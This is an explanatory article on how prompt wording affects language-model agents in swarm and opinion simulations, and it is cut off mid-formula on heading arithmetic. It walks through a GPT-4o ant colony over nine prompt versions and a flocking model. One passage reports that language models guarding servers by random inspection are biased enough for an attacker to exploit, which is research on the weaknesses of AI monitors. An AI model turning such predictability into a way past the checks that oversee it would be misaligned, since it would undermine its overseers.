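# How the wording of instructions to language-model agents changes group behaviour in simulations

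## How a language model comes to steer a simulated swarm

An agent-based simulation is a computer model of a group, such as an ant colony, a flock of birds or a population of voters. The modeller writes rules only for the individuals, called agents. Each agent acts on what it can detect nearby, and its actions change the surroundings of other agents. Over many steps, a collective pattern such as a trail or a flock may appear. Researchers use these models to find out which individual rules are enough to produce a pattern.

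In recent years some researchers have replaced the agents' program code with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The agents then follow a written instruction, called a prompt, instead of a coded rule. This lets modellers describe in plain language behaviour that they would struggle to put into equations, but the behaviour of the whole group may then depend on how they word the prompt.

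### From a rule to an instruction

A model of opinion that Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 shows how little a simulation needs. Each agent *i* holds an opinion, a number between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly in favour). At every step it adopts the average opinion of its neighbours:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j(t)$$

Here *N(i)* is the set of agent *i*'s neighbours. An agent whose three neighbours hold opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 moves to 0.5. The population reaches consensus from a wide range of starting opinions, though no rule in the program requires agreement. In 2002 Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause added the condition that an agent ignores neighbours whose opinions are too far from its own. With a cut-off of about 0.3, the population can split into groups whose opinions never converge.

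So even in ordinary code, a small change to a rule can transform the group's behaviour. But the modeller can see what changed, and cosmetic edits, such as renaming a variable, don't alter any of the averages the code computes.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula in this kind of model with a language model. One prompt turns an agent's number into a short post, a second asks for an updated opinion after the agent's neighbours have posted theirs, and a third converts the new text back into a number. The wording of any of these three prompts can affect the result, whereas the original model used a single sum. Ju and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from an instruction how the language model will carry it out, so they use the formula as a reference model and compare the language model's output with it.

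### One step in the life of an ant

The swarm simulations work much the same way, but with less text. Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to NetLogo, a simulation platform, and had it steer foraging ants and flocking birds. A layer of ordinary code sits between the model and the simulated world. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this layer the harness. It builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the agent's state.

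Each step begins with NetLogo describing in text what one ant can sense. In an example from the paper, the ant is at the nest and carries no food. It detects no pheromone, the scent that ants lay to mark a path, and the smell of the nest is strongest straight ahead. The harness sends GPT-4o this description with a standing instruction, identical for every ant, that sets out the task, the rules and the answer format. GPT-4o returns five entries: whether to move forward, which way to rotate, and whether to pick up food, drop food or drop pheromone. Code translates the entries into NetLogo commands and the ant moves. If it drops pheromone, this changes the description in the prompt for the next ant to pass.

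In the sample answer, this ant moves forward without rotating, although under the standing instruction an ant with no food and no pheromone cue should move away from the nest and rotate randomly. A program following that rule would have turned the ant. The example illustrates how a language model's interpretation of a rule can differ from a program's execution of it, but a single illustrative answer is not evidence of how often this happens.

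GPT-4o is also *stateless*, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each request has to contain everything the model needs. When an ant picks up food, NetLogo has to store that fact and include it in the description for the next step. The colony's memory is therefore outside the model, in these stored facts and in the pheromone on the ground. An agent may also interpret an ambiguous instruction differently from one step to the next, because the model keeps no record of its earlier interpretation.

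Other simulations give their agents a history by copying earlier events into the prompt. The modeller must choose how to write it, for example as a table or as a story. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat this as another choice that could alter the outcome.

### Temperature 0, and why answers still differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It assigns each candidate token a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

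$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring token has a probability of 45% at a temperature of 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, that probability approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at exactly 0, so at that setting software simply picks the top-scoring token every time.

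Jimenez-Romero and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make the ants' answers deterministic, but warned that GPT-4o might still occasionally depart from the rules. The same prompt can also get different answers, even at temperature 0.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes differing answers to identical requests mainly to the way servers batch requests. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user controls. The company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens,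 after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With code that fixes the order of the additions, all 1,000 were identical throughout, but generation was slower. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt such code, but someone who rents a model over the internet usually cannot count on it.

Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Such a tie seems likely when an ant senses two almost equal scents. A small difference can affect more later tokens when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced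 in such models.

One run of each is not enough to compare two prompts. A simulation's seed, the number that fixes its random starting conditions, controls the simulator's random numbers but not a hosted model's answers. Two runs with the same seed and prompt can therefore produce different results, and an effect of wording has to be distinguished from that variation.

### Four different things called a small wording change

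Accounts of these simulations use "small change to the prompt" for four different things. The ant prompts can illustrate all of them.

A *paraphrase* rewords an instruction and is meant to keep its meaning. GPT-4o received the sentence "Use highest pheromone scent to navigate to food when not carrying any." A paraphrase might tell an ant without food to head for the strongest pheromone. If the ants then behave differently, the model is responding to something the modeller did not intend to say.

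A *content change* adds, removes or alters an instruction or a fact, and can be as small as one word. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues, for example, inserted "only" so that their instructions told ants to follow the nest scent *only* when carrying food. The earlier version had left open what an ant without food should do with that scent. A different result after such an edit is not a sign of fragility, since a programmer would also expect a different result after changing the equivalent condition in code.

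A *change of presentation* gives the model the same data in another form. The first ant prompt listed the strength of the nest scent as 196.84 on the left, 196.39 in front and 195.76 on the right. A later one reported only that the scent was stronger on the left. The fact that matters for steering is the same, but NetLogo now does the comparison that the model had to do before. (Strictly, some information has gone as well, because the model can no longer see how slight the difference is. The border with content changes is not always sharp.)

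A *change to the permitted actions* alters what the agent can do. At first the ants could rotate left, rotate right or not rotate, and the researchers later added "random". When the model picks that option, NetLogo uses a random number generator to choose left or right, so the model makes only part of the decision. The change adds one word to the prompt but also requires new program code.

Only paraphrases and changes that affect nothing but presentation test whether wording matters when meaning stays fixed. With other changes, behaviour may improve only because the modeller has now specified the task or moved a difficult part of it into code.

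### How sensitive single models are

Most of what researchers know about prompt sensitivity comes from tests in which one model answers separate questions. In an early landmark study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the separator after a label like "Passage". Across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. Paraphrasing had similar effects in a later study of 20 models and 39 tasks, changing both the models' scores and their ranking (reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026).

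Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions in 12 templates. One conventional scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Under this method, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

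This is a serious objection to the older figures, but it is less reassuring for simulations. A simulator reads answers with a parser, a piece of code that accepts only one exact format, so an answer in another form may leave the agent with no usable command. In the first version of the bird simulation, most answers were unreadable for this reason. A formatting error that only distorts the score in a benchmark can therefore change what the flock does in a simulation.

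In the human check by Hua and colleagues, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of the sampled questions. At least one template changed the verdict on the other 27%, and on 48% of a set of very hard science questions. Average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These changes matter in a simulation because an agent acts on individual answers.

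*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether newer models are steadier. It tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, alongside open models. The table gives the loss of accuracy under the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level noise | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
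| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 0.0 points |

Larger and newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to paraphrasing, since paraphrases reduced GPT-5's performance more than that of a far smaller model from 2024. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the variation may be ordinary variation between runs. They also used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier for models to process.

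Reasoning does not reliably protect models from noise in their prompts. Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under word-level noise only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typing errors in its thinking mode than in its standard mode. Typos matter little in simulations, though, because code generates most of the text. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes a more relevant shift, in which newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt but can still react to phrasing, the output format and the available tools.

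Some wordings seem to be safer than others. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions, produced ten variants of each and had one model answer them all. Precise technical terms and explicit directions were associated with better and more consistent answers. This fits the experience with the ants, but it is weaker evidence about paraphrase than it looks. Some variants added irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness, which count here as changes in content. Scores were also capped at 100, so instructions with high average scores had little room to vary.

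### From one agent to the group

In all these tests, one answer has no effect on the next question. In a simulation it does, so the effect of a rewording can shrink or grow, as the opinion model shows. Suppose a rewording leads one agent to report 0.5 instead of 0.2. A neighbour who averages ten opinions moves by only 0.03. But agents usually share a prompt. If its wording raises every agent's update by 0.02, averaging cannot remove the error, because every agent makes it, and the whole population is 0.4 higher after twenty steps. A rewording can also have no effect on the simulation, when the model phrases its answer differently but the code extracts the same move.

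Real simulations mix these possibilities. Ants reinforce one another's trails, and some groups switch only when enough members do. Ye and colleagues changed how the prompt described an agent's character in a cooperation game, and compared play against fixed strategies with play between two language-model agents. Interaction between the agents increased the effect of the prompt change for three model families and reduced it for a fourth. We therefore can't predict what a swarm will do just from how sensitive a single copy of the model is. Researchers have to run the simulations to find out when a change in one agent's choices grows, shrinks or vanishes in the group.

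## An ant colony whose instructions were revised nine times

Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum needed nine versions of a prompt to get GPT-4o to reproduce a well-known ant simulation. They published all nine, with notes on what the ants did wrong under each, so readers can see how the colony's behaviour changed with the wording.

### The ants they were trying to match

Uri Wilensky wrote the original model in 1997, and it comes with the NetLogo software. Its world is a grid of squares with a nest in the middle and three piles of food. Every square has a level of nest scent, equal to 200 minus its distance from the centre of the nest, and a level of pheromone, which spreads to neighbouring squares and evaporates.

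The code is on Modeling Commons. An ant with food adds 60 units of pheromone to its square and turns towards the strongest nest scent, comparing the square ahead with those 45 degrees to the left and right. When it reaches the nest, it drops the food and turns round. An ant without food picks some up if there is any on its square. Otherwise, if the pheromone there is between 0.05 and 2 units, it turns towards the strongest pheromone. It ignores nest scent. Every ant then "wiggles", turning right by a random angle of up to 39 degrees and left by another, and takes a step forward.

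Ants carrying food lay pheromone, and other ants follow it to the food and lay more on the way back. This produces trails, although no line of the program describes one. The colony usually empties the nearest pile first, according to the documentation for NetLogo's *Ants* model. A trail to a distant pile takes more ants to maintain because the pheromone has longer to evaporate before the next ant reinforces it.

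The wiggle, a random turn that the program adds to each step, is important because it means a rule-based ant never has to decide to explore. The program also covers every case, since an ant either has food or doesn't, and there is a rule for each.

### Nine versions

Version 1 described the job in general terms: find food, mark the path to it with pheromone, and use nest scent to get home when carrying food. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues kept it short to find out whether GPT-4o would fill in the rest from its existing knowledge of ants. The ants often failed to follow the scents and sometimes walked away from the stronger one. Some released pheromone where the researchers did not expect it. The colony did not forage in an organised way.

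Version 2 added a tie-breaking rule, "Prioritize nest scent over pheromone trails when carrying food." An ant returning to the nest tends to follow a trail, so it senses both scents at once, and the pheromone can lead it back towards the food. The rule helped ants carrying food, but the researchers still saw contradictory moves when the two scents were about equally strong, even though the rule puts nest scent first regardless of strength. Ants without food turned aimlessly near the nest.

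Some ants also failed to pick up food, or to drop it when they got home, so in version 3 the researchers spelled out the ant's state. After "Nest presence: True" the prompt now continued "(You are currently at the nest)", with a similar note about carrying food. The ants became better at picking up and dropping food. This edit is the closest to a paraphrase in the series, since the note only repeats a fact already in the prompt. It would have been the most interesting edit to measure, but the researchers did not measure its effect.

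Version 4 gave ants without food their first rule, which was to follow the strongest pheromone. They became better at finding food where a trail existed. The researchers rewrote the rest of the instruction at the same time, although the paper presents the change as an addition. As printed, version 4 no longer includes the request from versions 1 to 3 to mark the path to food with pheromone.

In version 5 the researchers replaced the scent readings with words such as "Front" and "Left". The old readings were hard to use because NetLogo's nest scent changes by at most one unit in nearly 200 from one square to the next, so the three numbers in a prompt were always almost the same. With the new wording, the ants followed both scents much more consistently, but they still stayed near the nest when they sensed nothing.

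Version 6 brought back the missing instruction in a more precise form: "Release pheromone on food source and while you are carrying food." Trails grew stronger and other ants found food more efficiently. Some of this gain may have come simply from restoring what the rewrite in version 4 took out.

Version 7 added the word "only". Until then the prompt had read "Use nest scent to navigate back to the nest when carrying food", and some ants without food went home too. Strictly, the sentence does not forbid that. Write *C* for "the ant is carrying food" and *N* for "the ant follows nest scent home". The old wording gives

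$$C \Rightarrow N$$

and "only when" adds the converse, $N \Rightarrow C$. Wilensky's program needs no such word, because the code for following nest scent runs only for ants with food. With the new wording the needless trips home ended, and Jimenez-Romero and colleagues call the addition crucial. The ants still did not explore much.

Version 8 finally dealt with that by instructing an ant with no food and no pheromone to follow to "Move away from nest and rotate randomly". Ants went further out and found food in fewer steps, but their turns were lopsided, especially around the nest. Version 9 added "random" to the permitted rotations, which already included "left", "right" and "none", and their movement became more varied.

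### The situation without an instruction

Sorting the edits by situation makes the slow progress easier to understand.

| The ant's situation | First version with an instruction for it | Instruction | Later edits that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no pheromone | 1 | Follow nest scent home | 5: code names the direction |
| Food, pheromone | 2 (version 1 did not rank the scents) | Follow nest scent and not pheromone | 5: code names the direction |
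| No food, pheromone | 4 | Follow the strongest pheromone | 5: code names the direction; 7: nest scent no longer competes |
| No food, no pheromone | 8 | Leave the nest and turn randomly | 9: code makes the random turn |

Each run begins with every ant in the bottom row, no ant with food, and no pheromone anywhere. For seven versions, the prompt had no specific instruction for this situation. The researchers noted ants lingering near the nest in version after version, and the table suggests that the missing instruction was the reason.

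The gap also makes the other edits hard to judge. No ant can follow a trail until some ant has found food without one, so a better rule for following trails can't help a colony whose ants stay at home. Versions 4 to 7 might have looked more effective or less effective if the exploration directive had come first.

Most of these edits are content changes, but versions 5 and 9 took work away from the model.

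In the code published with *Ants GPT* (Jimenez-Romero, 2025), a Python function compares the three readings for each scent and writes the winning direction into the prompt. To follow a trail, GPT-4o now needs to do little more than copy "Left" from the description into its answer. The code also ignores commands to pick up food where there is none or drop it outside the nest, so those mistakes don't harm the colony.

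The code that now compares the readings also breaks ties. If the nest-scent readings on the left and right are equal and both are higher than the one ahead, the function reports "Front". An ant can get these readings when the nest is directly behind it, and "Front" is then the worst of the three answers. (Wilensky's ant would turn left.) For the same tie between pheromone readings, the function reports "None". These ties require a symmetrical position and may be rare, but rewording the instruction could not fix them, because the model never receives the readings.

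### Asking a language model to turn at random

The turns were still lopsided in version 8, even though the prompt asked for random ones. The settings alone would be enough to cause this, because at temperature 0 the same prompt gets the same answer, apart from the small server effects described earlier.

And the prompts were often the same. In the published code, the description has four possible entries for pheromone, two for being at the nest, three for nest scent, three for food on the square and two for carrying food. That allows

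$$4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 144$$

different descriptions at most. An ant searching in the open, away from the nest, the food and any trail, can receive only three of them, which differ in whether the nest scent is stronger to the left, to the right or in front. GPT-4o keeps no memory of earlier turns. If its top choice for one of these descriptions was "left", nearly every ant in that position would have turned left at nearly every step.

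The paper gives the temperature as 0, while the published code sets it to 0.1. This hardly matters. Suppose GPT-4o would answer "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Dividing the scores by 0.1 raises the ratio between the two probabilities to the tenth power:

$$\frac{p_{\text{left}}}{p_{\text{right}}} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58$$

The ant would then turn left about 98% of the time. A slight preference becomes close to a fixed rule.

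Raising the temperature would have helped less than one might expect, because language models are poor at choosing randomly even when their settings allow their answers to vary. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, at a temperature of 1. They asked for one random number per request, as in the ant simulation, and repeated the request 1,000 times for each of 15 probability distributions. Ten of the models failed a statistical test on every distribution. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, GPT-4o put 46.8% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D.

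In the test most like the ant colony, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, 2026) asked models to pick one of five moves with equal probability. The order of the options changed the models' choices. They favoured "up" when the prompt listed left, right, up, down and fire, but "left" and "right" when it listed up, down, left, right and fire. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in coin tosses, with several models nearly fair in one language and heavily skewed in another.

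Gu and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to 2, and then up to 10. The choices became somewhat more even but still failed the tests, and at the extreme settings the models often stopped producing answers in the required format. The models described the target distribution correctly in their reasoning but then did not follow it, so the problem does not seem to be a misunderstanding of what "random" means. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model can likewise state correctly that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time and still not produce heads at that rate.

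Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the reasoning version of the open model OLMo 3 gave "3" a probability of 69%. The version without that training gave every digit a probability of between about 6% and 14%.

None of these studies tested GPT-4o on the ant prompt, and the ant paper does not specify which direction the turns favoured. Still, the studies make some bias unsurprising, and they suggest that a newer model would not have removed it. Gu and colleagues asked three recent Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random. An attacker who has studied the guard's habits gets through 75% of the time if the guard chooses uniformly at random, but would have got through at least 96.6% of the time against these models.

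Giving the model a random number from outside does work. All the Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more could convert a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt into a fair choice among ten digits. Version 9 uses a simpler form of this remedy, in which NetLogo's random number generator picks left or right and the ant turns by half the usual angle.

Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, a method from 2026, is also a remedy, and it uses only the prompt. The model first writes a random string of characters and then derives its choice from it. This brought some reasoning models close to true random sampling. The method would not have suited the ants, because they were told to answer in under 45 tokens, which leaves little room for a string, and at temperature 0 an ant in the same situation would keep writing the same string.

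### An answer that breaks the rule

The sample answer described earlier, in which an ant at the nest moves forward without rotating, was a reply to this final prompt. The nest scent is stronger in front of the ant, so moving forward takes it towards the centre of the nest rather than away from it. The ant also does not use the "random" option that the researchers had just added.

The instruction may be part of the cause. An ant can locate the nest only by the nest's scent, but since version 7 the prompt has told ants to use nest scent only when carrying food. That restriction applies to finding the way home, but GPT-4o may have interpreted it more broadly. "Move away from nest" and "rotate randomly" also conflict, because an ant that turns at random can't be sure of facing away from the nest, and it has no option to turn round.

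In this case the mistake may do very little harm. The nest extends only about five squares from its centre, so an ant that keeps going straight comes out on the other side. The mistake would matter more if GPT-4o gave similar answers outside the nest.

This would be easy to check because there are few possible prompts. A run with ten model-driven ants and 1,000 steps needs about 10,000 requests to GPT-4o, and five runs need about 50,000, but these requests contain no more than 144 different descriptions. Someone could send each description to the model a few times and list the answers that break the instruction. Doing this for versions 6 and 7 would show which decisions the word "only" changed, without running the simulation. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues did not publish such a list.

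### Does the final version match the program?

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues compared version 9 with the original program and with a mixed colony in which GPT-4o steered half the ants and the program steered the rest. Each colony had ten ants and three piles of food, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. They ran each colony five times with different seeds and counted the food that reached the nest.

| Colony | Average food collected | Standard deviation between runs |
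|---|---|---|
| Model-driven | about 85 | about 7 |
| Rule-based | about 85 | about 20 |
| Mixed | about 95 | about 12 |

The researchers conclude that the model-driven ants gathered food at rates comparable to the originals. The averages are indeed the same, but with five runs each they are also imprecise. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages. When the standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ are unequal, the interval extends on either side of the observed difference by

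$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}} = 2.57\,\sqrt{\frac{7^2}{5}+\frac{20^2}{5}} \approx 24$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs, and $t$ is a multiplier that gets larger when there are few of them. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Comparison | Observed difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-driven minus rule-based | 0 | −24 to 24 |
| Mixed minus model-driven | 10 | −5 to 25 |
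| Mixed minus rule-based | 10 | −15 to 35 |

The model-driven colony could therefore be collecting up to 24 units less than the rule-based one, or up to 24 more, which is over a quarter of the total. Calling the two colonies "comparable" rules out a collapse of foraging but not a sizeable loss. If the spread between runs stayed the same, about 20 runs of each colony would narrow the interval to plus or minus 10 units.

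The difference in spread looks more striking, at 7 for the model-driven colony and 20 for the other, but it might also be chance. With so few runs, a standard test for comparing two variances gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The researchers' own tests seem to contradict this. They report p-values close to zero for the difference between the mixed colony and each of the others, but an effect size, Cohen's *d*, of only about 0.2 between the mixed and model-driven colonies. This is the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation, which for the final totals is about 10 divided by 10, or 1. Most likely, they ran the tests on the running total at every step instead of on the five final totals, which would turn five runs into 5,000 data points. The total at step 501 is almost the same as at step 500, so these points carry far less information than 5,000 independent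 ones, and the p-values would come out much too small.

The mixed colony's lead is not established, because both of its intervals include zero. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that fixed rules may handle the routine parts of foraging while the language model adapts better to uncertain situations, but they call for longer runs before anyone relies on this. Colonies usually need around 2,000 steps to clear all the food, and the researchers stopped at 1,000 to save time and money. The mixed colony brought home its first food after about 20 steps, against about 40 for the others, but with only a handful of runs, one ant finding food early by chance could produce that difference.

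Model-driven ants took an average of 23 steps to get home on single trips from the nearest pile, and rule-based ants took 21. The median search for that pile took 53 steps for model-driven ants and 39 for rule-based ants. However, some rule-based ants searched for much longer, and one wandered for 720 steps before it reached the second pile. The two colonies may have reached similar totals in different ways, with the rule-based ants usually faster but occasionally getting lost.

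The language model does not explain all of these results, because the two kinds of ant also have different senses in the published code. Model-driven ants smell the nest two squares ahead, and rule-based ants only one. Rule-based ants follow pheromone only between 0.05 and 2 units, while the model-driven ants' prompts include it at almost any level. A cleaner comparison would run the GPT-4o ants beside ants that have the same senses but follow the final instruction written as ordinary code.

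The prompt may also be specific to its model. Before June 2024 the researchers tried several other language models, whose ants dropped food at random and did not organise themselves. The researchers do not report whether rewording would have helped those models.

Only version 9 of the prompt went through the food-collection test, and the researchers published no scores for versions 1 to 8. The paper describes version 5 as a significant improvement and the word "only" as crucial, but these judgments are based on watching the ants. Version 9's result of 85 units can't be divided among the edits. A rough test of "only" would not have needed many more runs. If versions 6 and 7 had varied as little from run to run as version 9 did, five runs of each would have measured the word's effect to within about 10 units of food.

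## A bird flock that needed a compass convention

Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum also had GPT-4o steer birds, and stopped after five versions of the prompt. The ant prompts had grown into a list of rules for particular situations, but for the birds the researchers named three general principles of flocking and relied on GPT-4o to apply them. Most of the problems came from angles rather than flocking itself: which direction counts as 0 degrees, which way to turn, and whether the model had room to do the arithmetic.

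### Reynolds's three rules

The principles come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without scripting every bird's path. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them, by steering towards the middle of the group nearby.

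The GPT-4o prompts and NetLogo call these separation, alignment and cohesion (or "coherence").

The word "nearby" matters because in an earlier version, where boids steered towards the centre of the whole flock, a widely scattered flock converged on one point. The local rule barely turns a boid deep inside the flock, which has neighbours on every side, but it turns a boid at the edge inwards because all its neighbours are on one side.

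The rules can also conflict. Reynolds first averaged the turns they produced, but two opposite turns cancel out, and the boid then flies straight into whatever it should have avoided. So he limited each boid's acceleration per step and allocated it to the rules in order of priority. The ants needed a similar tie-breaking rule for when they smelled the nest and a trail at once.

NetLogo's *Flocking*, which Wilensky wrote in 1998, is a simpler version and was the reference model for the GPT-4o birds. Its birds fly at constant speed over a flat world, and the rules change only their heading. If the nearest neighbour is too close, a bird follows only the separation rule. Otherwise it aligns and then coheres. Each rule has a maximum turn per step. With the settings in the researchers' sample prompt, a bird can turn by up to 5 degrees to align and up to another 3 to cohere. These caps specify exactly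 how sharply a bird may turn, while a phrase like "move slightly toward", used in the prompts in *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025), leaves the amount to the model.

Coded flocks can also need delicate tuning, although according to the NetLogo documentation the exact details of the algorithm tend not to matter much as long as all three rules are there. Reynolds (2026) reports in *EvoFlock* that adjusting one aspect of a flock often shifts others, so he now leaves the tuning to a genetic algorithm. It adjusts 15 numbers for about two hours on a laptop, guided by a score for spacing, speed and avoiding obstacles. The resulting flocks are aligned even though the score doesn't reward alignment, but the boids do have an alignment setting that the algorithm can adjust. Reynolds could score thousands of candidates, whereas the GPT-4o researchers had five prompts and judged them mainly by watching the birds.

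### Five versions

In version 1, GPT-4o was instructed to work out a bird's new heading from the three principles and return it as JSON, a text format with named entries that a program can read. Most of the answers were unreadable because GPT-4o surrounded the JSON with explanations and formulas. In the code published with *Flocking GPT* (Jimenez-Romero, 2025), a bird whose answer can't be read keeps its old heading, so it looks like one that ignores its neighbours. The readable answers were also inconsistent, and no flock formed.

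In version 2, the researchers told GPT-4o to return only the JSON. The answers became usable and small clusters formed briefly. The researchers then compared GPT-4o's headings with those of the rule-based program. Some of the numbers were close, but the headings often pointed in opposite directions, so the researchers suspected that GPT-4o was measuring angles differently from NetLogo.

Version 3 added a statement that the simulation follows the compass convention. Larger clusters formed, but some birds still flew off in what looked like random directions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain these headings, it got them right if it wrote out its reasoning first but made mistakes when it gave only the number.

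Version 4 therefore added a "rationale" entry to the JSON. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but some birds still turned the wrong way, especially when they needed a small counterclockwise turn.

Version 5 told the birds to take the shortest way round. The clusters became larger and more stable, and the researchers judged them comparable to those of the rule-based model.

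The explanations in version 1 interfered with the parser, but they may also have helped GPT-4o calculate. Version 2 removed them, and version 4 allowed them again in a place where the parser could skip them. If the explanations did help, version 4 partly fixed a problem that version 2 had caused.

The order of the entries also matters. A language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so writing down a direction or an average can help it get the final number right only if it does so before giving the number. The final prompt lists "rationale" first, and the published parser indirectly enforces this order. It reads everything from the "new-heading" label to the closing bracket as the heading, so it couldn't read an answer that put the rationale after the number.

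The four edits changed the answer format, supplied a fact about the simulator, gave the agents room to write out their working, and added a rule for turning, so none of them is a paraphrase.

### Which way is 0 degrees?

On a compass, 0 degrees is north and angles increase clockwise, so east is 90. In mathematics, 0 degrees usually points along the x-axis, which is east on a map, and angles increase counterclockwise, so north is 90. NetLogo uses the compass convention. The conversion is

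$$\text{compass angle} = (90 - \text{mathematical angle}) \bmod 360$$

where "mod 360" means adding or subtracting 360 until the result lies between 0 and 360.

The prompt listed each neighbour's heading as an angle and its position as x and y coordinates measured from the bird. In the sample prompt one neighbour is at (0.53, −3.69), slightly east of due south. By compass it lies at 171.8 degrees. The mathematical convention gives 278.2, and the formula turns one into the other:

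$$(90 - 278.2) \bmod 360 = 171.8$$

For a bird heading 205 degrees, the correct direction to this neighbour is 171.8 degrees, which is 33.2 degrees to its left. If the model instead calculates 278.2 and treats it as a compass angle, the neighbour seems to be 73.2 degrees to the right, so the bird turns away from the neighbour it is trying to join.

The size of the error depends on where the neighbour is.

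| True direction of neighbour | Compass angle | Mathematical angle | Where the mathematical angle points on a compass | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 90 | East | 90 degrees |
| Northeast | 45 | 45 | Northeast | none |
| East | 90 | 0 | North | 90 degrees |
| Southeast | 135 | 315 | Northwest | 180 degrees |
| South | 180 | 270 | West | 90 degrees |
| Southwest | 225 | 225 | Southwest | none |
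| West | 270 | 180 | South | 90 degrees |
| Northwest | 315 | 135 | Southeast | 180 degrees |

This pattern could explain why the researchers saw some headings in version 2 that were about right and others that were reversed. It would also make the fault hard to recognise from watching the birds. A constant error would have made every bird veer the same way, but if neighbours are equally likely to be in any direction, the wrong convention reverses the turn half the time, so cohesion has no effect on average.

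This problem does not affect alignment. To match its neighbours, a bird needs only their headings and its own, all given as angles in the same convention, so their average is correct whatever direction 0 stands for. Only cohesion requires converting coordinates into an angle, along with separation if the model steers the bird away from a neighbour's position.

The final prompt opens its instruction with "Following the compass convention" but never defines the convention, relying instead on the model's general knowledge. The phrase had an effect because it told GPT-4o which convention to use, which the model could not have worked out from the rest of the prompt. Passing angles between two programs with different conventions would cause the same bug.

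### The short way round

Angles cause a second difficulty because 360 degrees is the same direction as 0. To change its heading from 10 degrees to 350, a bird should turn 20 degrees left, but plain subtraction (350 − 10) gives a turn of 340 degrees to the right.

The direction of a turn matters because a NetLogo bird can turn only 5 degrees per step to align. The correct turn takes it from 10 to 5 degrees, and the wrong one takes it from 10 to 15, further from its target. Without this cap, the direction would hardly matter, since turning 340 degrees right ends in the same heading as turning 20 degrees left.

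NetLogo has a built-in command for subtracting headings that avoids this. Its result is equivalent to

$$d = \big((\text{target} - \text{heading} + 180) \bmod 360\big) - 180$$

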